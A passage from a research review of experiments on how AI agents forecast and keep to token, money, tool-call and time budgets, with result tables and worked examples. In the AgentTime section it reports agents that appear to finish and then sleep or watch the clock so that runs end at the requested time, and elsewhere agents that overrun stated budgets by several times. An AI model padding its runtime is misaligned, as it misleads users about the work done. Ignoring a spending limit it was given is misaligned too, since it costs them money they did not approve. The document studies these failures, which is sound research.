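*Continue or Restart?* (2026) argues that a rule for abandoning and restarting coding runs should beat both restarting the same share of runs at random and letting them continue under the same token cap. If a monitor has only learned which bugs are hard, an operator could screen those out before starting a run. In the web research tasks, Li and colleagues got better results by letting an agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low than by intervening partway through.

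### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast resource use in an easier version of Sokoban with one box. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on 794 worked examples with the correct answers. Its accuracy at identifying which positions could still lead to success within budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%, on a test where half of them could.

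They take this to mean that the model could already make the judgement and only needed to learn the right form of answer. A starting accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing does suggest a problem with the form. But the experiment can't rule out that the model also learned from the examples what a lost position looks like.

Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost in 10.5% of the solvable cases. Supervised training on examples with fairly narrow ranges raised this to between roughly 20% and 54%, depending on the width of those ranges and the length of training. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. After both stages, the ranges contained the true cost in at most 47% of cases, and their midpoints were typically off by 28%.

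Models can reach higher coverage by giving up precision. Those trained on ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true value reached coverage of about 90% or more, but the midpoints of their ranges were typically off by about 170%. Results also differed by task. The same two-stage training gave coverage of 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for costs on Warehouse. On SWE-bench, the trained model produced no ranges that could be scored.

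Reinforcement learning failed without the supervised stage, with the model answering "impossible" every time. The reward scheme helps explain this. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, so always giving that answer earned 0.1 on average, while the untrained model's mixture of answers earned only 0.02. Even after supervised training, reinforcement learning from one starting point cut coverage from 53% to 13%.

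The training also carried over poorly to other tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. A developer would probably need to train on examples from each new kind of task.

### How much repeated runs vary

Even a good forecaster will be wrong about many individual runs if the same task costs a different amount each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Runs on the same bug differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, but on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

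Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

People's estimates of how hard a bug is to fix are poor predictors of how many tokens an agent will use on it. For about 7% of the bugs that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average bug that experts expected to take over an hour.

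Agents also tended to use more tokens on bugs they could not fix. Bai and colleagues compared 230 bugs that every model solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved bugs than on the solved ones, whereas Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. But the benchmark gave no credit for unused tokens, which may partly explain the extra use.

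### Why rereading dominates the bill

Agents fixing bugs used over a thousand times as many tokens as models answering questions about code in a chat. Most of the agents' tokens were input tokens, because the harness resends the history to the model at every step.

Suppose a run has 50 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 200 and tools return 800. The new text totals 50,000 tokens, but the harness also resends about 1.2 million tokens of old text. At the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues list, the model's writing costs 10 cents, the new tool output costs 5 cents, and the resent history costs 15 cents, even with a 90% discount for cached text. If the run were twice as long, the new text would cost 30 cents and the resent text about 62 cents.

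Bai and colleagues found that cached history was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. Individual steps became expensive when the agent brought in new material, such as by opening files or running tests. An agent that forecasts only the text it expects to write will therefore miss much of the cost.

Cutting an agent's history does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

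### Forecasts before the work begins

Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to estimate its token use before starting. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests but could not fix anything. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Most models predicted their output tokens better than their input tokens, and all of them underestimated both.

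The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Without the example, most models no longer followed the instruction to estimate. The two that still followed it underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task itself. Sonnet 4.5's forecast took about a third as many tokens as the task, and GPT-5.2's took less than 6%. Such forecasts could still help an operator pick out jobs that are likely to be expensive, but they are too rough for setting an exact budget.

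A separate program can make forecasts without extra calls to a language model. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of finished runs, using signs such as the length of the last request and the number of recent steps without progress. They compared it with four other methods, including the agents' own estimates, on 240 tasks and six agent models. Its average error was about 2% larger than that of the best alternative before a run began, but 28% smaller once the agent had completed some steps. Much of the useful information evidently appears only during the run.

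The program's ranges were also more reliable. At the start of a task, agents' ranges contained the true total 53% of the time, when they should have done so 90% of the time. The program's ranges contained it 82% of the time but were about twice as wide. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that using the program's forecasts to decide when to stop runs would use 21% fewer tokens than a fixed cap, with the same share of runs finished. This estimate also comes from replaying recorded runs, and it counts a run as finished whether or not the agent fixed the bug.

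### How the wording of a task affects its cost

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, varied the task descriptions, which the coding-agent experiments described so far had kept fixed. He wrote 12 versions of the description for each of five bug-fixing tasks, ranging from a full specification to a short account of what the user wanted. Using one model, Kimi K3, he ran each version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total.

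Cutting the full specification down to a heading and the user's account raised the average cost by 29.7%, with increases ranging from 13% on one task to 115% on another. The average is uncertain because there were only five tasks, and its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%. Removing a single part, such as the list of assumptions, usually made little difference. The level of effort affected cost more than the wording did. A typical run cost about 12 cents at the lowest level and 56 cents at the highest.

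No description made costs more predictable. Repeated runs with identical instructions typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.34, whatever the wording. The model's output made up 51% of the cost, a larger share than in the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smékal notes that this split depends on prices and how much of the history is cached, so it doesn't carry over directly to other models.

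He also tried predicting costs from measurements. A formula based on four of the tasks was typically off by 161% when applied to the fifth. After a single trial run of the fifth task, costing 11 cents, the typical error for other wordings and effort levels fell to 36%. The correlation between predicted and actual costs of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72, well above what Bai and colleagues found for agents' own forecasts, although the models and tasks were different. A budget would still have to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true average cost in 90% of cases. The method is most useful for jobs that recur, because the trial run may already finish a job that only needs doing once.

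In the same study, Smékal initially set a limit of 60 steps per run without measuring first. This cut off 112 runs, mostly those with sparse descriptions. When he repeated them with a limit of 120 steps, 108 finished successfully.

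## Experiments on how agents spend under a stated limit

An agent can forecast its spending badly and still keep to a budget by tracking what it uses, or forecast well and still overspend. Lin and colleagues scored only the forecasts. Other researchers have set a limit and recorded how much of it agents used and what the agents achieved. Many of their harnesses stop a run at the limit, so they can reveal when agents underuse a budget but not whether they would exceed it.

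### A running count of tool calls

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, researchers at Google and two universities studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool *i* has an allowance of *b*ᵢ calls, and the agent makes *c*ᵢ(*x*) calls to it on question *x*. The aim is to

maximise the share of correct answers, subject to *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool and every question.

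This limits every run, not the average, and the harness enforces it by ending the run when either allowance is gone. To compare spending, the researchers add up tokens and tool calls in money:

cost(*x*) = token cost + Σ *c*ᵢ(*x*) · *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the price of one call. They charge a tenth of a cent for each search or page visit, so most of the cost comes from tokens, and the limit on calls controls it only indirectly.

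The Budget Tracker, the running count of calls described earlier, begins with advice on how to use the budget and updates after each tool response. The advice is to run three to five varied searches at once and open two or three pages when at least 70% of the budget is left, and to run one focused search and open at most one page when 10% to 30% is left.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online.

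| Agent | Allowance per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the allowance tenfold improved the plain agent's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The agent stopped after about 14 searches, either because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck. With the tracker and an allowance of 10, the agent did about as well as the plain agent with 100, and cost 31% less.

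However, much of that saving came from the tighter limit, since the plain agent with an allowance of 10 calls cost even less than the agent with the tracker. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about 50 cents per correct answer for the plain agent with 10 calls, 53 cents for the agent with the tracker and 79 cents for the plain agent with 100 calls. The tracker recovered the accuracy lost under the tighter limit.

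With an allowance of 100, the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in all nine.

The plain agent had no count of its remaining calls, so it did not know when it was leaving some unused. Models also differed in how much they searched. With an allowance of 30 calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit on 9% of questions and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on 43%.

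### Planning and checking within the budget

The same researchers built a fuller system called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which are better for checking them. The agent searches on the broad clues first, because starting with a narrow one can use up many calls without finding anyone. It also keeps a branching checklist of its steps, including failed ones, and the calls each step used.

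When the agent proposes an answer, BATS has the model check it against every clue and look at the remaining budget. The model then makes one of three decisions:

- It accepts the answer if every clue fits.
- It continues on the same path if a few clues are still unconfirmed, the approach looks sound and enough budget remains.
- It pivots to another plan if it finds a contradiction, if its searches keep failing or if too little budget remains to complete the current plan.

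BATS keeps making new attempts, even after accepting an answer, until one of its allowances runs out. Before each new attempt, the model summarises what it has learned so that it doesn't repeat work. When the attempts end, a model picks the best accepted answer.

BATS, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 calls per tool, answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. It scored 46.0% against the plain agent's 31.5% on a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and 27.0% against 20.5% on a set of difficult academic questions.

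These gains also show that the plain agent underused its budget by stopping early, since more searching could have improved its results. But BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per BrowseComp question and cost about $1.10, roughly 11 times as much as the plain agent. Tests of simpler versions suggest that the tracker accounted for 2 points of the 12-point gain, planning and checking for about 4, and further attempts after the first accepted answer for about 6.

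Comparing costs at equal accuracy is fairer. On the Chinese questions, a version that stopped at its first accepted answer got over 37% right for about 23 cents per question. Running the plain agent several times and taking the most common answer cost more than 50 cents per question for similar accuracy.

### Later tests and a placebo

All the models in those tests date from 2025. The researchers later added the tracker to a coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, and tested it on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the agent fixed 55.4% of the bugs with the tracker and 36.8% without it. Both versions made about 46 calls and cost about 19 cents per bug. With a limit of 70 calls, the rates were 70.0% with the tracker and 63.0% without it.

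The gain was largest where the limit was tight, probably because a coding agent that isn't given the limit is often still working when the harness stops it, while one that is given the count can finish a repair in time. On simulated customer-service tasks with a limit of 10 calls, the tracker raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent used fewer calls.

These comparisons can't show that knowing the budget caused the gains, because only one of the two agents received extra text, and that text included advice. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) added a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. They ran a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 136 program-repair tasks, four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about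 two attempts.

| Cap | Added sentence | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Not enforced | States the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced | Neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Enforced | States the budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Under the enforced cap, stating the budget raised the repair rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, while a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The gain from stating the budget is therefore not evidence that budget awareness helped. The difference between the two sentences was 2.8 points in favour of the neutral one, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points in its favour to 0.7 against. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place.

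Both sets of results may be right. Nabi and colleagues' agent could only submit one complete program after another, so with two attempts it had little to plan. A coding agent with 50 calls can choose when to stop exploring and start editing. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its actions exactly but cannot reliably estimate its tokens. The 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is much larger than their placebo effect, but the model and tasks differed. Settling the question would require repeating the SWE-bench test with a neutral message in place of the count.

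### Agents that were free to overspend

When the prompt stated a cap that was not enforced, agents used six times the stated budget on average. In 121 of 544 runs, they continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 runs when the prompt mentioned no budget. However, the agents had no easy way to give up. Unless the program passed its tests, a run ended only at a time, turn or token limit, or after three replies without code.

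*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could stop at any time. The agents handled 765 requests by calling online data services. Each request came with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools. The tools were randomly priced between 5 and 50 units per call, so the budget covered about two calls at the average price. Some agents saw the prices and their spending so far, and others saw neither. The researchers also tested several methods that blocked any call the agent could not afford.

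| Method | Limit | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | Not enforced | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | Not enforced | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Fixed quota of calls per tool | Enforced | 0% | 46.4% | 0% | 57.7% |
| BATS | Enforced | 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% |
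| INTENT | Enforced | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Showing the costs prevented many overruns, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on about a third of requests, often by retrying failed calls. Both models are small and no longer recent, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The table also includes an outside test of BATS, which Liu, Tian and colleagues adapted to a single money budget. The adapted version beat the fixed quotas with GPT-4.1 mini but did slightly worse with GPT-5 nano, where it used almost six times as many tokens as an agent without cost information. BATS's advantage on web searches therefore does not extend to every model and kind of task.

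Lamb and colleagues measure the share of runs that go over budget and, among those runs, the average overspend as a percentage of the budget. They include the second measure because an agent that exceeds its limit by 1% in a third of its runs is much less of a problem than one that exceeds it tenfold.

### Planning ahead under a strict money limit

Liu, Tian and colleagues' method, INTENT, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A separately trained model imitates the tools, and the planner uses it to simulate the rest of the run, assuming that every call returns what the agent needs. The simulation produces a list of the calls the agent currently plans to make.

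Real calls often fail, and agents tend to retry them. INTENT therefore estimates the chance ρ that each call will satisfy the agent's purpose and divides the price by it, since a call that works half the time takes two tries on average. It approves the next call if the agent can afford it and

γ · Σ (price / ρ) ≤ remaining budget,

where the sum covers all the planned calls and γ sets how cautious the planner is.

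Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans a call that costs 10 and works 50% of the time, followed by one that costs 20 and works 80% of the time. The expected cost is 20 + 25 = 45, so with γ = 1 INTENT allows the first call. If the first call worked only 25% of the time, the expected cost would be 40 + 25 = 65. INTENT would then block it and show the agent the planned calls and their chances of success, so the agent could look for a cheaper plan.

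INTENT solved more requests than any other method in the comparison. Part of its lead over the agents that only saw their spending comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for answers that go over budget. In the runs that stayed within budget, those agents solved about 46% of requests with GPT-4.1 mini and 55% with GPT-5 nano. INTENT's 64% and 76% are still well above that, although the runs that stayed within budget may have been easier.

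The planner needs records of earlier tool calls for training, and it used about three times as many tokens as an agent that was only shown its spending. The 50-unit budget covered tool prices but not those tokens. Tool prices were random, so expensive tools were no more likely to be useful than cheap ones, which made saving money easier than it would be in most real markets.

### Finding the cheapest plan

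*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find the cheapest way to do a task, which is a different problem from staying under a spending limit. The agents had to arrange parts of a trip, such as a hotel or a restaurant, at the lowest total price, with no cap on that total.

Each task has five to eight steps, from identifying the traveller's preferences to making the final choice. A tool for one step costs between 15 and 25 units. Other tools combine several consecutive steps and cost the sum of the separate prices plus or minus a random amount, so the agent has to add up and compare the prices of different routes. If a combined tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible routes and an eight-step task has 2⁷ − 1 = 127.

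The main score is the share of runs in which the agent made exactly the calls on the cheapest route. GPT-5 did this in 95.5% of five-step tasks but in less than 75% of eight-step tasks. Models that listed more of the possible routes before choosing one scored higher.

In some runs, prices changed partway through without warning, so the agent had to notice this and plan again. In the hardest of these settings, GPT-5's score fell to 34.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on seven-step tasks fell from about 45% to about 10% after three price changes.

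An exact match is a strict test, and an agent that fails it may have overspent only slightly. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 spent an average of 0.06 more than the cheapest route, apparently in the same units as the tool prices. An agent that pays 97 when the cheapest route costs 96 fails the test but keeps to a budget of 100. If the budget is 90, even the cheapest route is too expensive, and the agent should ask for more money or decline the task, but CostBench does not test whether agents do this.

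### When exploring is worth its price

Some tasks penalize gathering information instead of capping it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reduces the reward for a correct result each time the agent checks something first. This discount works much like a shadow price.

In one simple test, a prize worth 1 is hidden in one of several boxes. The agent can guess at once or open a box to check first. Each check multiplies the reward by γ. With two boxes and γ = 0.8, one check reveals where the prize is and guarantees a reward of 0.8. The agent should therefore check if its best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and guess at once if the chance is 90%.

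Ding and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 such problems with three boxes. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when the prompt gave the odds for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. The lower score is weak evidence of how well the model reasons, because an agent without the odds lacks the information to choose well. With extended reasoning turned off, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of cases, even when the prompt gave the odds.

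To estimate the odds that a model would answer a factual question correctly, Ding and colleagues asked it how confident it was and corrected that confidence using its past accuracy. The agent then used this estimate to decide whether to look up a source. The corrected odds raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In another task, the agent wrote code to read a data file in an unknown format and could test its assumptions before running the code. A separate small model estimated the likely format from the file's name. Without these estimates, agents always ran a test first, whatever the relative costs of testing and trying the code, even after reinforcement learning. With the estimates, agents adjusted to the costs, but the average reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The large gain in the box problem thus shrinks when the odds are uncertain.

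### Dividing a budget among tasks

*R³-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents spend too much on one part of the work by giving an agent one allowance of actions for a whole set of easy, medium and hard problems. The agent sees how many actions it has left, and it labels the problem it is working on so researchers can see where the actions went. When the allowance is gone, the harness blocks further actions but still lets the agent submit its answers.

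*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a single budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. The prompt stated this total, the price of a web search and the number of searches so far. At $50 a search, for example, an agent could afford 200. Models often exceeded the budget when the prompt also stated how many searches remained, and lost track of it when they had to work that out themselves.

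Their results also show why an agent can be right to leave some of its budget unspent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search for every question. Searching only where it helped would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of the questions. When the model decided for itself, it searched on 32% but still scored 0.85, so it was searching about the right amount but on the wrong questions. Searching made another model, GPT-OSS-120B, give worse answers to about a third of the questions it could already answer well.

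Agents find it even harder to spend now in order to save later. In *AllocBench* (2026), an agent can spend part of its budget once to build a tool that reduces its spending on later similar tasks. Leading models could divide a budget well in an abstract version of the problem, but not when they had to decide which tools to build. Training on the abstract version did not reliably help.

### Overrun and underuse in the same experiment

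An agent that spends about the same amount whatever its budget will overspend a small budget and underuse a large one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14 web searches fit this pattern, though it could not see its allowance. In the INTENT experiment, agents spent less when they could see prices and their own spending. GPT-4.1 mini's average cost fell from 102 units to 43, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 146 to 38.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested for both failures under budgets that the agents could see and exceed. A local search cost 18 units, a broader web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. Some tasks needed only a cheap search, while others could be solved only with the deep-research tool, which the budget covered.

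On the cheap tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. The limits were tight. In one example, the budget was 90 and the intended route cost 82, so one extra search would have exceeded it. GPT-5.4 spent too little. It didn't use the deep-research tool on any of the 115 tasks that required it, and it gave up on 45 of them, reporting too little evidence.

Wu, Gong and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 rarely used the deep-research tool because it was saving money. They varied its budget from too little for the tool to more than enough, and the share of tasks on which it used the tool rose only from 0% to 3%. Lack of money therefore explains little of the low use. The model may have estimated poorly what the tool could find, or used the same approach regardless of budget.

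## Experiments on keeping to a time limit

An agent can save money or tokens by doing nothing, but time passes whether it works or waits. An agent can therefore run for exactly the hour a user asked for and still get little done. Researchers have tested whether agents stop on time and, less often, what they do until then.

### Working for a requested duration

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko built AgentTime from 222 tasks in 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, slide editing and AI research. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and added a sentence to each prompt asking the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times, starting afresh each time, and the requested times were usually about a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

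The agent worked inside a container, an isolated workspace on a rented computer. The timer ran outside the container, so the agent could not change the recorded runtime, though it could look up the time. For the exam questions, which came without tools, the researchers supplied a clock. A run could continue past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended it at twice the longest time requested for that task. Only 41 of about 2,000 runs reached the cutoff.

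The researchers scored each run by the factor by which it missed the requested time, so half the time and double the time both count as 2. They took the geometric mean of these factors as the typical deviation. Suppose a user asks for 60 minutes three times and the agent stops after 60, 30 and 240 minutes. The factors are 1, 2 and 4, and their product is 8, so the typical deviation is the cube root of 8, which is 2. A perfect agent would score 1. With an ordinary average of the runtimes, early runs could cancel out late ones.

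The table shows the results for one Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, and two OpenAI models. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time, which for a one-hour request means between 57 and 63 minutes. The last column shows how much longer the agent worked on the same task when the requested time was 16 times longer.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime |
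|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming-contest problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

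Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. Astra finished after the requested time in all 101 of its runs that the paper lists individually. Finishing late suits an instruction to work for a full hour, but a late run doesn't count under a strict deadline like the one in TML-Bench. Astra might stop sooner if the prompt described the hour as a maximum, but the researchers tested only one wording.

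### Model or harness

Fable ran in a different harness from the other two models, so the harness might have caused the difference. To check, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 exam questions and 16 longer tasks, with requested times of up to 80 minutes.

| Model | Harness | On time | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 |
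| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 |

Astra did worse in the unfamiliar harness but still kept to the time limit far better than Fable in either. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model. Both models adjusted their runtime to the request somewhat more in Codex, so the harness matters too. Part of Astra's drop may come from the intermediary service used for the swapped runs. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that service, 7 were on time, compared with 12 originally.

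Judging from its records, Fable overruns partly because it often starts thinking before it checks the clock and counts time only from that check. When asked in Codex to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself to the 75 seconds. It answered 15 minutes after starting.

### Ending on time and using the time

An agent can end on time by waiting. The researchers reviewed 158 Astra runs with clear, timestamped records and found that in 14 of them the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. All 14 were among the 49 longer tasks that Astra ended on time. In another 24 of those 49, it rechecked earlier work, and it was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end in only 11. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 comparable runs. Fable worked to the end in all four of its comparable runs, but four are too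 few to support a firm conclusion.

An agent that finishes early has few good options when the user has asked for a full hour. Rechecking its work may be worthwhile, and it could at least say that it finished early. Some waiting is harder to spot than a sleep command. On one exam question, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds. It had its answer after about 20 seconds and then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

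Extra time usually did not change the score. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but each agent scored the same at both on nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher at the longest on only 23% to 25%. Astra scored higher on 23% and lower on about 13%. Each score comes from a single run, so some of these differences are luck, and extra time may really help on fewer than 23% of tasks.

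However, many of the tasks left little room for improvement. Almost a quarter were exam questions, and on one of the two question sets Astra averaged 96% across all three durations. Time mattered more on some longer tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents engineering problems with more room for improvement, such as designing an aircraft, under a four-hour limit. Two GPT models worked right up to the limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped after about an hour on the aircraft task, although it read its deadline early and paced its work. An agent that stops early may be underusing its time, but it is disobeying only if it was asked to work for the full four hours.

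On most tasks, one long run did better than several short ones, even though agents in these tests could tell which of their attempts was better. The long run's lead was 13 points on training a model and 7 to 8 points on designing buildings and aircraft. Returns diminished as a run went on. On two other tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by 2 in the last.

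More work can even make the result worse. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. They could have avoided this by saving a copy of the best version, as recommended in the theory of anytime algorithms.

### Forecasts of running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent to forecast how many minutes a task would take, and compared the forecast with the time the agent took in a separate run with no requested duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents.

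| Agent | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 |

Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, compared with only 1.18 for requested durations. An agent with a clock can stop at a given time without knowing how long the task will take. Meeting a requested duration is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan several subgoals before a deadline.

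Garikaparthi found a similar bias on 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their forecasts weren't reliably related to the actual times.

GPT-5's estimates of duration also seemed to depend on how hard a task sounded. Garikaparthi gave the model 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder finished sooner, and it correctly picked the slower one only twice. The sample is small, but random guessing would do this badly only about 3% of the time.

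The agents forecast less time for themselves than for a person, so they aren't simply repeating how long a person would need. In an earlier part of the AgentTime work, Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times longer than it would, and Sol forecast about three times longer. For one large programming project, Fable forecast eight hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

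### Estimates afterwards

Estimating how long a finished run took should be easier, because the record usually contains clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their own runs on 23 tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that gave the elapsed time. They were about as accurate as usual when the researchers disabled the agents' tools or gave the model a copy of the record instead of the original session.

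The models' estimates became much less accurate when the researchers removed timestamps and other references to time from the record. Sol's typical error factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's grew about two and a half times and Fable's nearly doubled, both reaching about 2.6. This version of the record also left out the models' hidden reasoning, which may have made the estimates worse. Short exam questions accounted for much of the error, and without them the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

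A simple count of the visible events in a run's record tracks runtime about as well as the agent's own estimate does. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, this count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime in Claude Code, compared with 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. A developer who needs to know how long an agent has been working should record the time outside the agent.

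Agents that work together may also pass wrong time estimates to one another. An early post on the AgentTime research, *your agents are not time aware*, describes records from AI Village, a project in which several agents share tasks. After an agent had seen another's estimate of elapsed time, its own estimate was usually within 2 minutes of the other's, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Agreement among agents is therefore poor evidence that a deadline is still some way off.

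### Why time forecasts run long and token forecasts run short

These results appear to conflict with the experiments in which agents underestimated their token use. In the comments on that post, the AgentTime researchers say BAGEN reached the opposite conclusion to theirs.

The agents were forecasting different things. Suppose an agent expects a task to take 10 steps of a minute each, but it takes 20 steps of 15 seconds. The agent finishes in 5 minutes instead of 10. But it has taken twice as many steps, and because the harness resends the history with each one, it may have used about four times as many input tokens as it expected. The same misunderstanding of its own work would then make its time forecast too long and its token forecast too short.

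This explanation fits what Bai and colleagues found, since their agents underestimated input tokens most. It fits BAGEN less well, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens at each step. Resent history therefore can't account for their result, although unexpected extra steps could.

The experiments also differed in when agents made their forecasts and in which models were tested. In BAGEN's main experiment, agents forecast the remaining cost at every step, while in AgentTime they forecast the total time in advance. This difference in timing can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts made at the start were also too low in BAGEN's pilot study and in the work by Bai and colleagues. The AgentTime models were newer and ran at maximum reasoning effort, whereas those in BAGEN used little or no reasoning. To separate these causes, researchers would need to have the same agent forecast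 both minutes and tokens on the same tasks.

An agent that makes both errors may drop work that it had time to finish and start work that it doesn't have enough tokens to finish.

### Negotiating against a clock

A negotiator who waits too long to settle can lose the whole deal. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two agents play an employer and a job candidate bargaining over seven issues, including salary, holidays and starting date. Each agent had a private table of what every option was worth to it, and some trades could benefit both.

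The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation deducted speaking time at 150 words a minute, so the average message in the main experiment, at 93 words, used about 37 seconds. Both groups learned the total time at the start, but only one also saw before each turn how many seconds remained.

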